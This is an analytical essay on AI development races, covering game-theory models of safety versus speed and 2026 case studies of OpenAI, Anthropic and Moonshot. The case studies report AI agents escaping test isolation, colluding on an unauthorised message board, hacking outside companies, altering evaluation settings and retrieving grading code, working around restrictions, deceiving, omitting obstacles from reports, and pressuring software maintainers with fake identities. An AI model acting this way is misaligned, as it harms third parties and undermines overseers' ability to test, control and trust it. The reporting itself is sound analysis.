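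If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 1 − 1/1.5 ≈ 0.33 and 1 − 1/4.5 ≈ 0.78, the same figures that Han and colleagues give. In their simulations of 100 teams, unsafe play took over at *p* = 0.6 and safe play at *p* = 0.9, consistent with these thresholds. When *p* is between 0.33 and 0.78, all the teams would gain if everyone were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Below 0.33, the teams' own winnings are highest if they all ignore safety, but the model has no bystanders.

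In the model, a small speed advantage is nearly as tempting as a large one, because finishing slightly ahead wins the entire prize. If unsafe teams are only 10% faster, safe play still needs *p* to exceed about 0.70. In a real race, luck would often outweigh a 10% difference in speed, so the model exaggerates how tempting a small advantage is.

The model also disadvantages the safe team by giving it no prize when the unsafe team suffers its setback. That makes sense if the setback ruins the whole field, but after an ordinary accident the safe team could carry on and finish. If it then collected the full prize, the 0.78 threshold would fall to about 0.54.

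More competitors make caution harder to sustain. Han and colleagues find that with five teams, safe play spreads only when *p* exceeds 0.94, because a single careless team can beat all the careful ones. Caution may be easier to sustain when competition is uneven. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) runs the same game on networks in which a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became much less common on these networks but hardly changed on a regular grid where every team had the same number of rivals.

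The length of the race also matters. If the finish is very far off, teams gain mostly from what they earn each round, and the final prize has little influence. At *p* = 0.6, unsafe teams dominate a short race but lose out in a long one, because they face a steady risk of a setback and the chance that customers will find out about the safety shortcuts and refuse their products.

### Who bears the harm?

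In the model, *p* is the chance that the unsafe team loses its own winnings. Only this and the risk of being found out slow the team down. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the setback also takes some or all of the safe rival's earnings. For a short race, the thresholds stayed the same because the rival had almost nothing to lose and the unsafe team still lost everything.

They did not test a case where the unsafe team escapes most of the damage. Suppose an accident does damage equal to everything the unsafe team has gained, but the team bears only a tenth of it and strangers bear the rest. A 90% chance of an accident then reduces the team's winnings by 9% on average, so its effective *p* is 0.09. The table shows each team's winnings at *s* = 1.5.

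| | *p* = 0.6, team bears all the harm | *p* = 0.9, team bears all the harm | *p* = 0.9, team bears a tenth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe team against a safe team | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Safe team against an unsafe team | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe team against a safe team | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.37 |
| Unsafe team against an unsafe team | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Average for a safe team in an even mix | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
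| Average for an unsafe team in an even mix | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.02 |

When the teams bear only a tenth of the harm, an unsafe team does four times as well as a safe one. Two unsafe teams also do better than two safe ones, so the teams no longer have a reason to want a safety rule. If strangers' losses are included, two unsafe teams produce only 0.08 each, compared with 0.50 each for two safe ones.

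A higher chance of an accident would not restore the deterrent against cutting safety. Even if an accident were certain, the team's effective *p* would be 0.1, far below both thresholds. At *p* = 0.9, safe play would spread only if the team bore at least about 86% of the damage.

The size of the damage matters as well as the share the team bears. If an accident did ten times as much damage as the team had gained, bearing a tenth of it would cancel the gain. But a company cannot lose much more than it owns, so once its share of the damage reaches that limit, the prospect of greater harm to others does not make it more cautious.

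An actor's attitude to collateral damage affects its choice of safety level only when some of the harm falls on others. If all the harm fell on the team itself, a selfish team and a considerate one would choose the same level. As more of the harm falls on strangers, their choices differ more, because only the considerate team counts that harm. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 belonged to an army that suffered from the mistakes and had a strong reason to fix the problem. By contrast, when a Molniya drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Russia lost only a cheap aircraft that it was going to lose anyway.

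Companies are somewhere in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer will soon lose money if its AI model deletes customers' files, but if the model helps a user make fake intimate images of someone, the harm falls mostly on a person who was never a customer.

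### An experiment with paying players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a version of the race game online. They recruited 471 people, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran an imaginary company and competed with one other player.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step and the unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately. Against a safe opponent it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for playing safe, and against an unsafe opponent it earned 2, compared with 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

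A player who won or tied could lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With these payoffs, players should in theory switch from unsafe to safe play when the maximum risk is somewhere between 60% and 90%.

The players didn't make that switch. Those facing a 60% maximum chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 90%, although the researchers had predicted a difference before they collected the data. The researchers had also predicted that people who took more risk in a separate gambling task would be more likely to be unsafe in the race, but they were not. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, seems to have chosen the unsafe option somewhat more often than the others, although a caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

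The clearest other pattern the researchers found was imitation. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and in the simplest version of the analysis that includes the opponent's last move, the odds more than doubled.

They also conclude that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, while those who were ahead became more careful. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that a comfortable lead makes it easier to be cautious, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, an effect that was barely statistically significant. That estimate applies when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the same analysis found a slight effect in the opposite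 direction. A simpler analysis found no clear effect of being behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns only after their predictions failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Their experiment also put only the players themselves at risk, so it cannot show whether people cut more corners when strangers could be harmed. If the results hold up, they suggest that a risk to oneself restrains people less predictably than the thresholds imply, and that one reckless competitor can make a careful one reckless too.

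### Splitting up the incentive to race

A shared catastrophe would hurt both the team that caused it and its rivals, but that team has no selfish reason to count its rivals' losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much of the incentive to race comes from this and how much from the desire to win.

Three AI labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

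Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab the answer is about 8.3% a month, measured in cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over time. It has three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Reduction in hazard needed per month of delay |
|---|---:|
| Profits now are worth more than profits later | 0.25% |
| A lab ignores what a catastrophe would cost its two rivals | 0.50% |
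| An earlier arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the market | 7.5% |

If a single rule set the pace for all three labs to maximise their joint profits, only the 0.25% would remain. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

The 7.5% rests on Gan's assumption that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, not on measurements of real companies. Gan then made the contest strong enough to explain that share. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk is 25% instead, the hurdle for a racing lab falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month.

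The effect attributed to the contest also depends on the order of Gan's calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each lab count its rivals' losses eliminates only 39%. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger reacts three times as strongly to any reward for speed. At the lower risk level, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference when averaged over both orders, so most of it comes from labs ignoring their rivals' losses.

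Even a lead that isn't decisive can cause this much haste. In the main scenario, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the market, compared with 33% if all three are level. If the contest is half as sensitive to timing, the takeoff period lengthens to about 29 months and the risk falls to 49%.

Extra safety work reduces risk less than one might expect, because labs use some of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model, when every lab devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls only to 54%, but a common rule with the same level of safety work would bring it down to 4%. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it sets no limit on speed.

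*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar problem, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. If the market is large enough, firms race for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work), even though reaching it would leave them worse off on average.

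### Can a shared danger make rivals slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that cutting safety can win a technology race. In their setup, two firms choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research progresses at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's models get ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

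A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which the paper expresses as a single "effective hazard":

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, keeping to a safe pace is stable, but a race in which both always go at full speed is not.

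With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, both firms would prefer a safe pace. But if the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it will race too, because racing earns it 0.3448, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down for a while. Between the two limits, the outcome therefore depends on what the firms expect of each other, and both can race even if neither is reckless.

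Restraint is harder when firms see each other's progress only at a model's release, because one of them can build up a lead before the other reacts. In the middle range, a safe pace may survive only if the delay before release is short. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint would be easier if firms counted some of society's losses as well as their own. A firm indifferent to those losses slows down only when the danger to its own profits is greater.

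Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a simplified version of the argument, the first side to deploy a powerful AI causes ruin with probability *q*, and each side then loses *D*. Otherwise, the first to deploy wins a prize *V*. If a side is certain that its rival will deploy anyway, deploying first gives it (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, and waiting gives it −*qD*. The expected loss from ruin is the same either way, so the side deploys however large *D* is. Tan calls the conditions in which both sides rush to deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region". Smaller disasters before then would not stop them either, because the prize would still be available.

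Fudenberg and Koh differ from Tan on how a rival would respond to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other, slow down together and keep earning. In Tan's race, the other side is already accelerating and the loser gets almost nothing. Tan acknowledges that in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable when the harm from ruin exceeds the benefit of being first, but he replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins.

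Tan's remedy is to put the harm back on the side that causes it. If that side had to pay enough for a disaster, its losses would no longer be the same whether it deployed or waited. Sharing the prize would also help, as it does in the model by Bova and colleagues.

His argument applies poorly to ordinary collateral damage. A global catastrophe might happen whichever side deployed first, but two armies' drones hit different people. If Ukraine fields a crude autonomous drone, it endangers civilians whom Russia's drones would have left alone. An actor that cares about those civilians would count that harm even if its rival were going to deploy anyway, while an indifferent actor would ignore it in either case.

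### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that being first is valuable and predict what rivals will do to get there, so they are weak evidence that a reckless winner keeps its lead.

**Copying.** In the game by Han and colleagues, the loser gets none of the prize. In Ukraine, though, each army had its own version of the other's drones within about 18 months. Giving the safe team part of the prize after it loses to an unsafe one adds copying to the game. If the safe team gets a quarter, even when its rival suffers a setback, the 0.78 threshold for *s* = 1.5 falls to 0.60. If it gets half, the threshold falls to 0.33, which is also the point at which the teams do better by all being safe. Quick copying would then remove the conflict between each team's interests and those of the group, but only if the teams themselves bear the harm.

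In the drone war, copying seems to have been fast enough to matter. It would matter much less if the first team could use its lead to stop the others from finishing, as Tan assumes it could with AGI.

These models leave out countermeasures. No player can build a jammer, hang a net or repair the software flaw that a rival wants to exploit, though each of these would reduce the prize. A war in which the sides keep adapting to each other is more like the long version of the race game, in which teams live on what they earn each round, than a short race for one large prize. Recklessness should give less of an advantage in such a war, unless an early success brings a permanent gain.

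In the models, safety work takes time or money, but many safety tests also show whether the product works. A developer who skips such tests may have to repair the product later, and *s* has to include that lost time. A team that needs ten months with proper testing will take eleven if skipping the tests saves two months but adds three months of repairs. Its *s* is then 10/11, or about 0.91, so the careful team wins the race even if the accident never happens.

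## Do cautious AI developers lose ground to less cautious ones?

Cautious AI developers have lost fairly little ground to less cautious ones so far. In 2026 caution delayed one OpenAI product by at most seven weeks and lowered a Chinese model's score on one test by about ten points. Weak control has also set developers back, through lawsuits and weeks of lost training time. The most serious threat to a careful developer's business came from a customer, the US Department of Defense, which wanted fewer limits on how it could use the product.

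No company in these cases was careful or reckless throughout. OpenAI withheld a model on safety grounds less than three months after its AI agents broke into other companies' computers. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed dangerous material from a model before letting anyone download and alter it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, part of its most capable line of models, on 3 September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

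When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Deception and overreach also do the most damage in that kind of work, because nobody is watching each step.

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the shelved model. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway, in which case there was no lasting delay and it lost a few weeks' sales of one product.

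OpenAI had other products to sell in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions two cheaper models released in between, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The safety document for Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated 26 October.

OpenAI's own test results suggest that no rival got far ahead during the gap. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives scores for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The older Astra, which OpenAI kept selling throughout, was therefore about 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's model. If the delay had badly hurt OpenAI, its September model would probably have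 trailed its rivals by November. However, this is a single test that OpenAI chose to publicise, and Anthropic's score leaves out nine tasks that a fallback model handled.

The delay did not produce a clearly safer model than the one already on sale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the report's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". If he is right, OpenAI's seven-week delay resulted from a moderate standard, and a stricter developer would have waited longer.

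### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous Kimi. The share of tasks it failed doubled. The model still kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over the previous Kimi, or about five-sixths.

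These two scores are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on what a developer loses by being cautious, because the model, the developer and the computers are the same for both. However, they measure only hacking. Companies that test their clients' defences need a model that can hack, so Moonshot made its model less useful to legitimate customers as well as to criminals.

There is no sign that the filtering delayed the model. Moonshot published the trained parameters on 4 November, twelve days after the launch, but developers often stagger the two for commercial reasons. The model also kept its position in general ability despite the lost points. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

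Moonshot chose what Kimi learned carefully but took much less care to keep control of the model afterwards. The loss in hacking skill has no fixed end date, but anyone who downloads Kimi can shorten it by training the model further on the material that Moonshot left out. This takes data, skill and computing power, so the filter will stop casual misuse better than it stops a well-funded group.

### The Hugging Face break-in

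In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

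The damage also reached OpenAI's own systems. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in November, on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. A developer cannot trust a test that the model being tested can alter, so this would trouble even a developer that cared nothing for Hugging Face.

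OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks it halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. When it published the account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were "a significant number" of other jobs. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no monetary figure.

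OpenAI tightened its rules partly because of the break-in and partly because it had early evidence that Astra might be able to attack well-defended computer systems by itself. A developer with no past incidents might also have slowed down after seeing that evidence.

OpenAI also chose some of this delay out of caution. A reckless developer could have repaired its test environment, apologised to Hugging Face and restarted training within days. It would still have had to fix the grading system and shut its agents out of its own network. The two-week pause and the delayed run are therefore an upper limit on the delay that weak control forces on a developer.

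Monitoring places a continuing demand on computing power. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its stronger models for unauthorised access and other dangerous behaviour whenever the models use tools in training or testing. It estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed amount of computing power, a fully monitored programme can therefore do only 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, of the work it could do unmonitored.

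That is a substantial added cost, but it is small compared with the pace of improvement. 钛媒体's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* counts 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the newer model did better on Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of the cost. If costs fell threefold at a steady rate over 75 days, about 12 days of progress would offset a 20% surcharge. The comparison is loose, because the price drop applies to customers on one test and the surcharge applies to research. Even so, a rival that skipped monitoring altogether would probably gain weeks from the computing power it saved.

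### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

Penalties could cost OpenAI more than the repairs. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case has only begun, so its only certain effects on OpenAI so far are legal fees, lost management time and some damage to its reputation.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could hurt the provider more than a fine.

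Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, a developer could cause serious harm before releasing a model and face no penalty under these rules.

The legal risk still matters because a successful lawsuit would make the company pay for some of the harm it caused, as Tan recommends. This risk is a weaker deterrent for a developer with few assets or customers where its victims live.

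### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution among the large developers, but it has had similar failures. On 9 October 2026 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

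Fortune reported that in July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the message as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Also in July, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainers to accept the code, according to an item on the website of US congressman Ted Lieu's office. The institute said no harm resulted.

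Anthropic called the overall impact of Claude's actions minimal, but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This makes its tests less realistic, because a copy of the web on a private server never behaves quite like the original. Customers want agents that can book, buy and look things up on live websites. If the suspension lasts, Anthropic will either release such agents with weaker evidence about how they behave or spend time building better copies.

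A less cautious developer could leave the connection on. It would get more realistic results and catch ordinary faults sooner, until one of its agents caused an expensive accident that halted the trials. Good containment therefore lets a developer that wants to sell agents test more, because it allows realistic trials without such accidents.

### Pauses

Both companies have also stopped training, sometimes because of an incident and once without one:

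| Developer | Time in 2026 | What it stopped or delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | By early September | Some advanced training | Attacks by its agents |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents |
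| Anthropic | November | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported the second of these. In one of the incidents behind OpenAI's September pause, an agent practising web searches reached a public chatbot service and caused users' images to leak. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. OpenAI says this pause hurt its competitive position. It has an interest in saying so, because it was arguing for shared limits that would also bind its rivals.

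Anthropic's six-week training delay is the clearest example here of voluntary caution. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, postponed the start of training from November to January to allow more time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Although it favors waiting, it has settled on about a quarter of the 60 days Amodei had earlier called for.

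That delay may set Anthropic back commercially by less than six weeks, because engineers can prepare data and run smaller experiments while they wait. The actual setback will be clear only when the model is released. The theft of a model could erase much more than six weeks of Anthropic's lead, because the thief would acquire the whole lead at once.

A shortage of computing power can look like caution from outside. In September, OpenAI halted new subscriptions to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month service, while it was also discussing a safety pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributes the halt to demand for Astra that exceeded the company's computing capacity. Sales that OpenAI lost that month because of the shortage were not lost because of caution. A training pause may even have eased the shortage, if OpenAI could use the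 idle computers to serve customers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense was about what a customer may do with a finished model. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to require that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic would not remove its two exceptions.

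Amodei defended them in a public statement on 26 February. His argument about weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that the best AI models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

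The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Judging by their public statements, the two sides disagreed more about who should have the power to forbid military operations than about what the military should do now.

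On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation can keep a supplier out of other companies' military work as well as the Pentagon's own. Anthropic sued in March. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That forecast came from a party to the case, but the possible loss he described is far larger than the $200 million contract.

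The government argued in court papers that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the military had violated one of the company's limits. Anthropic replied that it could not do this once Claude was running on the military's classified networks. The government's argument makes sense for a buyer, because an army wants to control its weapons and a supplier with a veto reduces that control, even if the supplier uses the veto to protect civilians.

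The courts issued different interim rulings. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon designation made under another law. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic while the case continued, but other agencies could use Claude. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

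OpenAI took much of the opportunity. It announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks the same day Trump issued his order. xAI had accepted the department's terms earlier that week. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. The contract forbids the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

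OpenAI's limit is weaker than Anthropic's, because Directive 3000.09 permits some autonomous weapons once they have passed testing and review. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when OpenAI signed it, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. If that is right, OpenAI won the business by adopting the government's limits instead of its own, but it still kept a limit.

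The dispute is good evidence that a careful developer can lose a customer by restricting use. It is weaker evidence that skipping safety work wins customers, since less testing was not why the Pentagon chose OpenAI. It also does not show that the military gained a working autonomous weapon any sooner. If Amodei was right, a company that agreed to supply one would still have had to solve the reliability problem he described.

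### What do buyers pay for?

Some argue that controllable AI sells better, because customers will not trust an agent with valuable work if it lies about the results or exceeds its instructions. Others argue that buyers choose whatever is fastest, cheapest and most capable, and notice safety only when it gets in their way.

The shelved OpenAI model fits the first view quite well. A business that asks an agent to tidy its accounts does not want it to open other programs without permission, and a false report that the work is finished may be worse than no report. The model OpenAI did release, GPT-6.2, drew similar complaints. Keverenge writes that early testers saw it fall into unproductive loops and end tasks too soon, despite impressive test scores. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed late improvements. Better control of the model would have fixed some of what the testers disliked.

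OpenAI's advertising fits the second view, since it sold GPT-6.2 Astra largely on its test scores and on prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. Customers can check a price much more easily than a model's honesty, and the harm from dishonesty may appear months after the purchase. A developer that cuts prices by spending less on alignment could therefore win sales before its customers discover any dishonesty in the model.

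These views conflict less once we distinguish the customer's control over a model from the supplier's restrictions on its use. Nearly every buyer wants a model that follows its instructions, but far fewer want one that refuses them. The Pentagon needs weapons that hit the right target, but it objected to Anthropic's contract terms. A company that tests clients' defences wants an agent that stays inside the client's network, but would rather have Kimi without the filter.

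Market pressure should therefore support safety work that makes a model obey its user, but do little for work that protects other people from the user. Military safeguards divide similarly into those that serve the army and those that serve only bystanders. Some buyers do care about outsiders. The day after Trump's order, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and many new users said they were supporting Anthropic's position. But consumers' sympathy is hard to turn into lasting revenue, and many of those users may have been curious about a company in the news.

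A supplier's restrictions also reassure some business customers, who don't want to be associated with a scandal. But the supplier can satisfy these customers by refusing a few notorious requests, without doing the slower work of finding out whether its model deceives people.

### Are less restricted developers ahead?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, even though their developers give up control of how people use them. If dropping restrictions brought a large advantage, one might expect these developers to lead. Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's test scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

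However, the comparison is weak evidence about caution because the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. If a Chinese developer with half the computing power is three months behind, it might still be saving time by doing less safety work, and might be ahead if it had equal computing power.

Computing power does not explain everything either. Amazon owns some of the largest data centres in the world, yet its open-weight model, Ergo, trails Moonshot's. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its computers, or may lack some of Moonshot's skill. At least among models that anyone can download, Chinese developers with restricted access to chips have done better than Amazon, which faces no such restriction.

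Releasing a model's weights is also a poor measure of recklessness. Moonshot filtered its training data, which many closed developers might hesitate to do if it meant losing nearly ten points. OpenAI keeps its models on its own computers, where it can watch and withdraw them, but its agents still attacked outside companies. The open-weight lag is therefore a difference between two ways of distributing a model, not between careful and reckless developers.

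Copying also narrows the gap. A developer can train a model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, and so get some of the benefit of a rival's research without paying for it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation when it released GPT-6.2. Distillation helps a follower stay close behind, but it requires a leader to copy and is unlikely to put anyone in front by itself.

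A three-month lead gives the best closed developers some room to be careful. If Anthropic led Moonshot's Kimi by 13 weeks and then fell six weeks behind schedule while Moonshot stayed on schedule, Anthropic would still be seven weeks ahead. The closed developers have much less room against each other. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were 0.3 points apart, so a delay of a few weeks could decide which company had the better model for that season. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts the most risk-taking when competitors are this close. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore put more pressure on each other to hurry than Moonshot puts on either of them.

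Their recent behaviour does not fit that prediction very well. OpenAI withheld a model and Anthropic postponed one while they were almost level. They may have expected to lose little ground by waiting, or feared that another incident would set them back further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. If a less careful rival moves clearly ahead during one of these delays, that will test the claim better than anything that happened in 2026.

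## What can a safety-focused developer do about a less cautious rival?

A safety-focused developer can do the most about a less cautious rival when the rival's lead will be short. It can keep its own limits, speed up its safety work, and help likely victims protect themselves before the rival's methods spread. These measures would not be enough if the first company to reach some level of AI could stop everyone else from catching up. The developer would then need rules that bind its rivals as well.

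### Staying at the frontier

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks a careful company should build some of the most advanced models itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his aim a "Race to the Top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety methods for others to adopt, and its reputation for care attracts staff whom other companies also want. When someone joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

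The best evidence for Amodei's view is the spread of safety frameworks, in which companies set out the precautions they will take as their models grow more dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Such frameworks have since formed a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Those laws also bind companies that don't care about Anthropic's example. But in September 2023 most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model, so Anthropic did not have to lead the field to influence it. Amodei accepts that his strategy still works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully.

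He also concedes the main objection, that a company at the front speeds up everyone else. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more risk when its nearest rival is closer. A careful company that catches up with a careless one may therefore lead the careless one to take more risk.

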